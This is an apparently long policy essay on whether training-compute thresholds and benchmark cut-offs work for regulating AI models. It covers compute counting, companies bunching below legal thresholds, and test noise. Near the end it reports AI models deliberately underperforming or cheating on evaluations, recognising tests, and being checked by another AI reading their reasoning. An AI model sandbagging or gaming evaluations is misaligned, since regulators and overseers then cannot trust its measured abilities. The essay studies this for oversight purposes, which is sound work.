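Comparing a single pair of models can support almost any estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 after about 2.1×10^25 FLOP of training. Fourteen months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, which took about 10^24 FLOP and scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index (125.5 against 125.8). This implies a roughly fourteenfold reduction in compute each year, close to Epoch's guess. But Epoch notes that GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 a month after Grok 4's release with about a fifth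 of the compute. Extended over twelve months, that would be a 5^12-fold reduction, or 244 million times, which is absurd. Companies differ in skill at any given moment, and simple comparisons over time include that difference in the measured progress.

It is also unclear whether every developer gets these savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer model designs in small experiments and attributes 72 percent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, whose advantage grew with the amount of compute. If that holds for the largest models, part of what looks like progress in methods is available only to developers who also buy a lot of compute, which would help a compute threshold stay meaningful. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the European threshold.

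### Training after pre-training

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model useful, usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and at most 14 percent in the large models they knew of. That advice is now out of date because developers use reinforcement learning on a large scale, having the model attempt problems and adjusting its parameters to favour the attempts that succeed.

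A 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind shows how much further training can improve a model after pre-training. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 on GPT-4o, using less than 10 percent extra compute. o1 scored 77 percent on a set of very hard science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, and 95 percent on hard mathematics problems, compared with 50 percent. According to the article, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer, so the comparison overstates the effect of training alone.

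DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because its score rose during reinforcement learning itself, from 10 to 71 percent on a high-school mathematics competition. This stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A threshold based on total training operations would count that compute, but it would give each operation the same weight as one in pre-training.

Overall progress has sped up with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows the best score on the Capabilities Index rising by 14 points a year since they arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so more compute still explains part of the progress.

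### Computing power at the time of use

A reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers a question, and none of this counts towards its training total. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes cases where extra compute at this stage solves problems that larger models can't. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a user with enough computers might therefore raise a model from below a regulatory threshold to the level of models above it. But a model of GPT-4's quality probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute without a lot of further research.

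Tools have a similar effect. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gives a model access to files and software, which makes it a far better programmer without further training. Including all this in a threshold would be difficult, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every regime attaches its duties to training compute and none to use. It still considers thresholds a reasonable way to pick out models at the training stage.

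### Learning from a larger model

Developers can also use distillation to transfer abilities with little compute, by training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Meta used distillation to make its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. Regulators usually count only the compute used to train the student, although much of the student's ability comes from the teacher's training.

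Distillation is a smaller problem for compute thresholds than it seems, at least if the aim is early warning. A distilled model can approach the capabilities of the larger model it learns from with little compute, but according to Epoch AI, distillation doesn't give developers capabilities beyond those of the largest models. The larger model has to be trained first, and its training compute is probably above the threshold.

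### Models on the wrong side of the line

Looking at particular models is the clearest way to judge training compute as a proxy for danger. This table lists models in rough order of compute, with compute estimates and scores from Epoch's index.

| Model | Date of scored version | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | About 3×10^24 | 136.5 | No |
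| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 3×10^24, plus reinforcement learning | 139.3 | No |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | About 3×10^24 | 140.4 | No |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1×10^25 | 120.9 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 125.8 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 127.7 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4×10^25, possibly several times more | 137.2 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | 138.7 | Yes |

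The compute figure for the Chinese models comes from the forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* and covers only pre-training. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so the same figure applies to both. Even if the true figure were twice as high, all three models would be under the European threshold. Yet each scores well above Llama 3.1 405B, which took about twelve times as much compute, and above every pre-2025 model in the table.

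Progress over time could explain most of that gap, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are from the same generation. Grok 3 took roughly 150 times as much compute and scored two points higher, which is within the margin of error. This is much stronger evidence than Hooker had in 2024, though xAI's extra compute may have produced gains that the index's tests don't measure.

Training compute can also be hard to estimate, as GPT-4.5 shows. Epoch AI's list gives the model 6.4×10^25 FLOP, an estimate from its test scores that puts it below the American threshold. Epoch has separately estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performed a third of 10^15 operations a second, the total was between about 1×10^26 and 5×10^26, which is at or above the threshold. The chip count is the better evidence here, because estimating compute from test scores assumes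 that compute and capability go together, which is the claim being tested.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, was a clearer exception. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 150, nearly 13 points higher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model because applying them to one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. Epoch AI also found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the very largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. Transformer had defended thresholds in 2024 on the ground that the best language models were consistently those with the most training compute,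 which was no longer true by 2025.

It is unclear whether the most capable models are again the ones trained with the most compute. The strongest models of 2026 score far higher than earlier ones, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 in September. But Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, so it doesn't cover them. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning would soon use so much of the compute budget that developers could no longer expand it without a large increase in the total. If that forecast was right, total compute may be a better guide to which models are most capable now than it was in 2025, provided regulators count reinforcement learning.

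### Which mistakes matter

Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU's compute threshold but is less capable than several models below it. If the threshold only triggers a review, Meta has to notify an official and run some tests, which can show that the model is unremarkable. If the threshold permanently settles the model's legal status, Meta bears heavy duties that the developers of those more capable models avoid. Covering too many models is therefore a serious fault in a threshold that settles legal status, though tolerable in one that only triggers a review.

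DeepSeek-R1 is the opposite case. Here, filtering is the weaker of the two uses of a compute threshold, because a model that the filter misses goes untested and no later stage can correct the mistake.

How much it matters when a compute threshold misses a capable model depends on whether regulators want early warning or control. DeepSeek released R1 about a month after OpenAI released the full version of o1, which scored slightly higher and which Epoch AI believes was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A regulator who had tested o1 would have had a fair idea of what R1 could do. For early warning, a threshold needs to catch only the first model to reach each new level of ability, and the developers who spend the most on compute are still likely to get there first.

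A training-compute threshold gives only brief warning of a dangerous ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that frontier abilities tend to reach models that run on a personal computer within a year. The threshold will therefore fail to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation soon after it first appears, because the models that spread it will be small. If a developer first reaches the ability through a method that needs less compute, the threshold gives no warning, and regulators would need a power like the EU's to designate models below it.

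## What happens to models and companies close to the line?

A developer that trains a general-purpose model with 9.9×10^24 FLOP has few EU duties beyond documentation. If it trains the model for 2 percent longer, the total passes 10^25 FLOP and the heavier duties for systemic-risk models normally begin. The extra training probably makes no noticeable difference to what the model can do. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's new enforcement powers include evaluating models and restricting their access to the European market. Those powers cover general-purpose models on both sides of the threshold, but a company above it has more duties that it could be found to have breached.

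A cliff like this puts a lot of weight on the developer's arithmetic, and training compute is harder to count than it sounds.

### Two ways to count

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two methods. The hardware method looks at the machines:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

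Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is usually between 20 and 60 percent, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

The parameter method looks at the model and its data:

Training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the computer works out how to adjust the parameter.

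Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13), or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. A more detailed count that includes the extra computation for long texts gives 4.06×10^25, so the simple formula is only about 7 percent too low.

The hardware method gives a less certain total for the same model, because outsiders seldom know how close to peak speed the chips ran. Meta reported that training took about 31 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 operations a second. If the chips ran at 50 percent of that speed, which the European Commission assumes in its worked examples, the total was 5.5×10^25 operations. If they ran at 35 percent, it was 3.8×10^25.

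The parameter method is easy to misapply because it counts only active parameters, and many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6×10^25, far above the European threshold. Some authors also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so their totals are half the number of FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes this convention.

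Experts disagree about which method to prefer. Erben and colleagues favour the hardware method for regulators because it works for any style of training and reveals less about a company's secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an association of leading AI developers, accepts both methods but calls counting operations more precise. Epoch AI counts operations where it has enough information. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They estimate that the difference is unlikely to exceed a factor of about two.

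### A model just below the threshold

A factor of two is small next to the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but it can easily change which side of a line a model falls on. If a model took 7×10^24 FLOP to train, 30 percent below the European threshold, a developer whose method overestimates compute by a factor of two would calculate 1.4×10^25 and notify the Commission. A competitor whose model took 1.4×10^25 FLOP, and whose method underestimates compute by the same factor, would calculate 7×10^24 and not notify the Commission.

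The European Commission lets developers choose how to estimate compute, provided they write down their assumptions and, in their best judgement, the true figure is within 30 percent of the one they report. This turns the sharp threshold into a band. A developer whose model took just over 7×10^24 FLOP could honestly report just over 10^25 and cross the threshold. One whose model took 1.3×10^25 could honestly report exactly 10^25 and stay outside the presumption, which applies only above that figure.

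At least one real model is close to this band. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) presents a fully open model from Swiss public institutions with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The formula puts it at 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's tolerance, its makers could report at most 9×10^24, which is below the threshold. A hardware estimate twice as high as the formula's would put the model above the threshold, at about 1.3×10^25, and the Swiss team would then lose the EU's exemptions for open models.

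Erben and colleagues want developers to submit both estimates and regulators to average them. They recommend the geometric mean in the main text of their study but the harmonic mean in an annex. For estimates of 7.4×10^24 and 1.4×10^25, the geometric mean is about 1.02×10^25 and the harmonic mean about 9.7×10^24, so the choice of average determines whether the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold.

They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20 percent of the total compute. They argue that compute thresholds are meant to separate models by factors of ten, so errors of this size don't matter much. I find this convincing for nearly all models, but for a model at 1.1×10^25 the skipped operations could determine which side of the threshold it falls on.

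### What counts as training

Even if developers could measure compute perfectly, they would still need to know which operations to include. The Act's preamble includes activities meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The Commission therefore asks developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

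Generating synthetic data can add a lot to a model's compute total. Suppose a developer uses 4×10^24 FLOP for training, and half of the training text is synthetic. A model of the same size wrote that half, and the developer kept one draft in ten. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so writing ten drafts takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training on the one the developer keeps. Generating the text therefore adds 6.7×10^24 FLOP and brings the total to about 1.07×10^25.

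The European Commission would count all of this, including the discarded drafts, unless the synthetic data is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would count only the original 4×10^24, because other developers could train models on the same text, much as they use human-written text. Some companies also object that much of the synthetic data they generate is never used in the final training run.

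Excluding the compute for all generated data would go too far, however. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the self-play because the moves were useful mainly for training that program at that stage. Reinforcement learning in current language models raises the same issue, since the model produces many attempts and learns from some of them.

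Helper models, such as those developers use to grade a model's answers, cause less trouble. The Commission does not count the compute used to train them. It also excludes the teacher's training in distillation, so a student that takes 2×10^24 FLOP to train on the answers of a 2×10^25 teacher is below the threshold. Counting the teacher's training would put the student at more than twice the threshold. Running the helpers usually adds little compute. When the Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu model, a version of Llama 3.1 405B, to prefer better answers, that stage took about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training.

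Models built out of other models produce the widest disagreement. Suppose a developer joins ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one large model that, like DeepSeek-V3, uses only some of its parts for each token. The Commission's guidelines include the compute behind all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26, ten times the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, because a model built this way mostly draws on abilities that its parts already have. That gives 10^25, which doesn't cross even the European threshold. They concede that a developer could use their method to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, but they see no evidence that this would become common.

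Merging is different because it blends the parameters of several models into a single new set. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to train any shared starting model once, then add the compute spent on each version. Ten versions of a 9×10^24 FLOP model, each trained further with 2×10^23 FLOP, would therefore count as 1.1×10^25 FLOP when merged. Counting this way might put developers off a useful technique.

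Safety training adjusts the same parameters as any other training, so its compute also counts toward the threshold. A developer at 9.8×10^24 FLOP that spent another 3×10^23 on teaching its model to refuse dangerous requests would cross the line. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because techniques that make a model safer often make it more capable too, and regulators would have trouble telling the two apart. For now the problem is limited to developers already very close to the threshold, because conventional fine-tuning takes so little compute, but safety methods that rely on reinforcement learning could make it worse. The Commission does exempt testing, including deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, so a developer never has to test less to stay below the threshold.

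### How companies behave near a line

Economists have studied how businesses respond to rules that start at a certain size. In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Between 1995 and 2007, for example, a firm of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined French firms over those years and found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Researchers call this pattern bunching, and drug weights in American federal cases show it too.

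Garicano and colleagues estimate that the French rules that start at 50 employees cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the cost to the whole economy at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages are slow to adjust, as they tend to be in France, and at 0.9 percent if wages can fall freely.

Some of the bunching may also exist only in the reported figures. In a study for the French statistics office, *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés sur la taille des entreprises françaises*, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much weaker pattern in payroll records than in tax returns. Some firms had apparently kept hiring but reported fewer employees. Misreporting could also be a problem for compute thresholds, because floating-point operations are far harder to count than employees.

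After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets, including regular tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, found signs that banks near the Act's thresholds held back their growth. Critics complained that the $50 billion threshold covered regional banks whose failure wouldn't threaten the financial system. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, but allowed the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules to banks with at least $100 billion.

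Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $210 billion in assets, which put it above the old threshold and below the new one. In a review led by its vice chair, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser rules and gentler supervision that followed the 2018 law. It estimated that under the earlier rules the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required cash and easily sold assets in December 2022.

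Defenders of the 2018 law reply that the Federal Reserve could have kept strict rules for a bank of that size and chose not to. They add that the official tests of the time didn't examine the kind of sharp rise in interest rates that hurt the bank, and that customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, far faster than the liquidity rules assumed. The higher threshold removed some protection, but it isn't clear that the protection would have saved the bank.

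### Do AI developers do the same?

Nobody appears to have documented models bunching below a compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months, which means that many developers are not treating it as a ceiling. Several strong models, including Apertus and the DeepSeek models, lie somewhat below it, but there are simpler explanations than avoidance of the threshold. Apertus was trained on at most 4,096 chips, and DeepSeek had good reasons to economise on compute regardless of European law.

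This is weak evidence that the thresholds have no effect. French economists could compare firms with 49 and 50 employees because they had records for thousands of firms. AI researchers have a few dozen large models, and most of their compute figures are outside estimates that might be wrong by a factor of two. If five companies all stopped at 9×10^24, the estimates could easily range from 5×10^24 to 2×10^25, and nobody would notice a cluster. The Commission has also had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

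A threshold could also influence how developers train their models, even without visible bunching. Erben and colleagues expect compute thresholds to favour techniques that need less compute and to discourage some that need more now but might pay off later. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, object that compute thresholds abandon the EU's usual aim of writing laws that don't favour one technology over another. Amazon and Microsoft were among the supporters of their project, though the argument doesn't depend on its funding. If two models are equally dangerous, it is hard to see why the one trained with more compute should carry more duties.

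Some developers might go further and deliberately avoid a threshold by under-reporting their compute or not declaring a model at all. Erben and colleagues suggest several checks, such as comparing the two estimates, asking cloud providers for records, protecting whistleblowers and looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. These would probably expose a very large hidden training run, but they are much less useful near the line. For example, they suggest treating the two estimates as evidence of a breach if they differ by more than a factor of ten, so the comparison would not flag a company that under-reported its compute by 20 percent. At least among models close to 10^25, the duties are therefore most likely to fall on scrupulous developers that round up.

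### Making the drop smaller

The usual reply to these concerns is that a sudden jump in obligations matters only if it is large, and I think this is mostly right. In California, a smaller developer that crosses 10^26 operations owes only brief release reports and incident reports. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of that size cost about $70 million, and no sensible company would redesign it to avoid those reports. Measurement errors also matter less, since a developer wrongly placed above the line loses very little.

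The reply is weaker for the European threshold, especially for small developers. A run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million at the same prices. If the extra European duties cost a hypothetical $700,000, they would add 10 percent to the cost of the run. OpenAI would hardly notice, and it does much of the testing anyway, but a university or a start-up might well decide to stop at 9×10^24. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of compute falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year. At that rate, the run would cost about $1.6 million after five years, and the same duties would add over 40 percent.

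Legislators can spread the duties over several thresholds so that crossing any one of them adds fewer duties. The table compares two hypothetical laws that impose the same duties on the largest models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of duties with one threshold | Cost of duties with four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3×10^24 | $0 | $0 |
| 3×10^24 to 10^25 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 10^25 to 3×10^25 | $1,000,000 | $220,000 |
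| 3×10^25 to 10^26 | $1,000,000 | $620,000 |
| Above 10^26 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A developer that goes from 9×10^24 to 1.1×10^25 FLOP pays an extra $1,000,000 under the law with one threshold and $200,000 under the law with four. The drawbacks of having four are lighter duties for models between 10^25 and 10^26, some new paperwork for developers below 10^25, and more thresholds to dispute. Some duties, such as incident reporting, are also hard to divide into levels, but testing can be more or less thorough. An inexpensive duty below the main threshold would also help with the measurement problem. If every developer above 5×10^24 had to submit both estimates of its compute, regulators would at least know which cases were close.

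Existing laws already scale duties roughly by size, as with the EU's lighter duties for smaller general-purpose models and California's revenue test. The EU's 2026 amendments also softened the sudden loss of privileges when a company outgrows the legal definition of a small business. According to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies now share some of the privileges that the AI Act gave to small ones. Companies that keep growing will still lose these privileges eventually.

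Another way to soften a threshold is to delay its effects. Since a reform in 2019, most French obligations at 50 employees apply only after a firm has stayed above the line for five years in a row, so a firm can take on extra staff for a busy season without triggering them. Delay can be dangerous when a company grows quickly. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but the American rules used average assets over four quarters and then allowed time to adjust, so its first official stress test under the new rules wasn't due until 2024, a year after it failed. Delay suits AI models even less, because a model has its full abilities on the day of its release and a newer one may well replace it before a long grace period ends.

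## Do cut-offs on test results work better than compute?

A regulator who worries about what a model can do could test it directly instead of relying on the uncertain inference from compute to capability. A capability test would have picked out DeepSeek-R1, which the European compute threshold missed. More efficient training methods don't undermine such a test, because a score counts the same however many operations it took to reach.

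One drawback of test cut-offs is that nobody can test a model before it exists, which is why Heim and Koessler wanted compute as a first filter and tests afterwards. The other is that a test score, like compute, is a proxy, and it can go wrong in ways that a count of operations can't.

### A legal test made of benchmarks

The EU AI Act lets the Commission judge a model's capabilities using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers. It doesn't name any benchmarks or set a cut-off score. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose a method for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that uses a varied set of general benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises).

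The next step is to combine the scores. Researchers collect the scores of many existing models on each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so a single scale captures most of the differences between models. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, finds that scale by weighting the benchmarks so that the weighted total captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The regulator then compares a new model's total with that of a reference model.

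This invented example applies two sets of weights to the same scores for two models. Real analyses usually put the scores on a common scale first, a step I leave out here.

| Benchmark | Reference model | New model | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80 | 78 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60 | 66 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| MATH Level 5 | 80 | 76 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| HumanEval | 90 | 92 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

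With the first set of weights, the new model scores 76.0 and the reference model 75.5, so the new model counts as highly capable. With the second set, the new model scores 77.1 and the reference model 77.5, so it doesn't count as highly capable. The weights depend on which models the researchers include, so a model near the threshold could change status because other companies released new models.

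Comparing a model with a reference model suits the Act's wording better than 10^25 FLOP does, because the legal question is whether the model matches the most advanced ones. But someone has to choose the reference. Hardly any other models will qualify if it is the best model of the day, but dozens will if it is two years old. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the enforcement authority, which would weigh legal, policy and risk considerations. They also want a multidisciplinary expert group to oversee the choice of benchmarks, and a review of the whole approach every six months.

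Like the compute thresholds, this one describes where a model stands relative to others. None of the four benchmarks measures whether a model can help someone break into a power station. A combined score may be a good way to choose which models to examine more closely, but it is little help in predicting what the examination will find.

### Luck near the pass mark

A test samples a model's ability, and samples vary. Suppose a law applies extra duties to any model that answers at least 80 percent of a 50-question test correctly, which means 40 questions. If the model's true success rate on questions of this kind is p, and each question is independent, the chance that it reaches the cut-off is:

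P(at least 40 correct) = sum, for k from 40 to 50, of C(50, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(50 − k)

C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the model gets right. A model with a true rate of 78 percent should stay below the cut-off but reaches it 44.5 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 85 percent should reach the cut-off but falls short 12 percent of the time.

| True success rate | Chance of reaching 40 out of 50 | Chance of reaching 400 out of 500 |
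|---|---|---|
| 75% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 78% | 44% | 15% |
| 80% | 58% | 53% |
| 85% | 88% | 99.9% |

A longer test makes misclassification much less likely, except for models almost exactly at the cut-off. The most informative tests of dangerous abilities tend to be the hardest to lengthen. Trivia questions are easy to add, but a realistic hacking exercise may take a specialist weeks to build, and each data point in a trial with human participants may be expensive.

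Repeated testing makes the problem worse if the developer can choose which result to report. Reaching the cut-off brings duties, so some developers would prefer to fall short. Suppose a developer tests its 85 percent model three times, with 50 new questions each time, and submits only the lowest score. The chance that the model escapes the duties rises from 12 percent to 32 percent. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance or running the test itself.

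### Tests that run out of room

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when the test came out in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025, after which companies largely stopped reporting scores. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent unless it has seen the answer key, and a legal cut-off of 95 percent would catch only models that had.

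Scores on GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks in the European proposal, also bunched near the top soon afterwards. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, reported that the leading score rose from about 75 percent in December 2024 to 85 percent the following October. Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling* gives 94.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and puts all the frontier models between 91 and 95 percent. The test has 198 questions, so at most eight questions separate them. Chance alone moves a score of 95 percent by about 1.5 points in either direction, so differences between a frontier model and a reference model at that level are mostly luck.

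Hobbhahn and colleagues' six-month review is meant to address this, since the expert group can drop a worn-out benchmark and add a harder one. But it is difficult to keep the scale constant, because a total of 76 on the old set means something different from 76 on the new one. Epoch AI's index handles this better than a simple weighted sum would, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty together with each model's ability, so adding new tests doesn't restart the scale.

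METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies risks from AI, tried to avoid the ceiling by measuring ability in hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs the model on the same tasks. Finally, it fits a curve to the results:

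Success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50 percent.

This works well while the test contains many tasks that are too long for the model. According to METR (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds on most of those, the 50 percent point lies beyond the end of the data, and METR has to extrapolate. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is 32 hours if k is 1, about 58 hours if k is 0.7, and about 20 hours if k is 1.5. With k fixed at 1, a measured success rate of 75 percent would give 24 hours, and 85 percent would give about 45.

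METR's real estimates show the same spread. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Understanding AI reports about 12 hours for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66. If a law applied to models with a time horizon of at least 40 hours, a working week, METR's measurements couldn't show whether either model was covered.

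Choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) found a mistake in how its statistical model handled regularization, a technique that stops a curve from following noise in the data too closely. Fixing it cut the estimated time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less. Corrections like this are ordinary in research, but they would be awkward if a company's legal duties depended on the estimates.

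To address this, METR began adding longer tasks in January 2026, though METR (2026) acknowledged that a new set of tasks slightly changes the quantity being estimated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval around the estimate for Mythos Preview, whose upper bound is 6.5 times its lower bound, covers nearly ten months of progress. They add in the report's full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

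METR's tests lack longer tasks, and most of the tasks they do include have answers that a computer can check, unlike much valuable work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the more open-ended tasks in the November report. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

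OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests how much a time horizon can depend on the tasks used to measure it. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. By METR's definition, that is a time horizon of around three hours, against up to 27 hours on METR's own tasks. The two figures come from different models and methods, so the ratio between them isn't precise. But a lawmaker who wrote a 20-hour cut-off into a statute would have to specify which tasks to measure it on.

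### A low score may mean a weak test

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluators gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A test result is therefore usually a lower bound on the model's ability. How far it falls short depends on the testers' skill and budget for elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. Outside evaluators are often at a disadvantage because they may get a few days with a model that refuses dangerous requests, while its users will have months to find better methods.

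The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of system on 5 percent of its tries. An attacker who can make 50 attempts and see whether each one worked would get in at least once 92 percent of the time, even though an evaluator would record an average success rate of only 5 percent. For tasks like this, a cut-off of 50 percent would be far too high, and the right figure would depend on how many attempts the attacker can make.

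A different problem is deliberate underperformance, by either the developer or the model. A developer could train a model to do badly on the topics a regulator tests and restore the ability later. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend safeguards against companies that do this. Commercial incentives give some protection on general benchmarks, because a company can't easily advertise a score of 95 percent to customers while reporting 70 to the Commission, but they give none on tests of biological weapons capability, where no company wants the top score.

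A model might also underperform on purpose without being told to, if it recognises a test and has learned to expect consequences from a high score. METR looked for this when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), another AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. METR expected this approach to need considerable work as models improved, presumably in part because it relies on models writing down what they are thinking.

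Models have since got better at spotting tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that an environment which looks realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. This doesn't always make models look better behaved than they are. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how evaluators would judge them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were of some use for ranking models. But a legal cut-off depends on the score itself, so a useful ranking isn't enough.

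### What happened to the companies' own cut-offs

AI companies have more experience with evaluation cut-offs than regulators do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties security and other safeguards to what the company's models can do. One threshold in the 2025 version was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological and similar weapons. This threshold is a standard, and Anthropic tried to put numbers on "significantly" to apply it.

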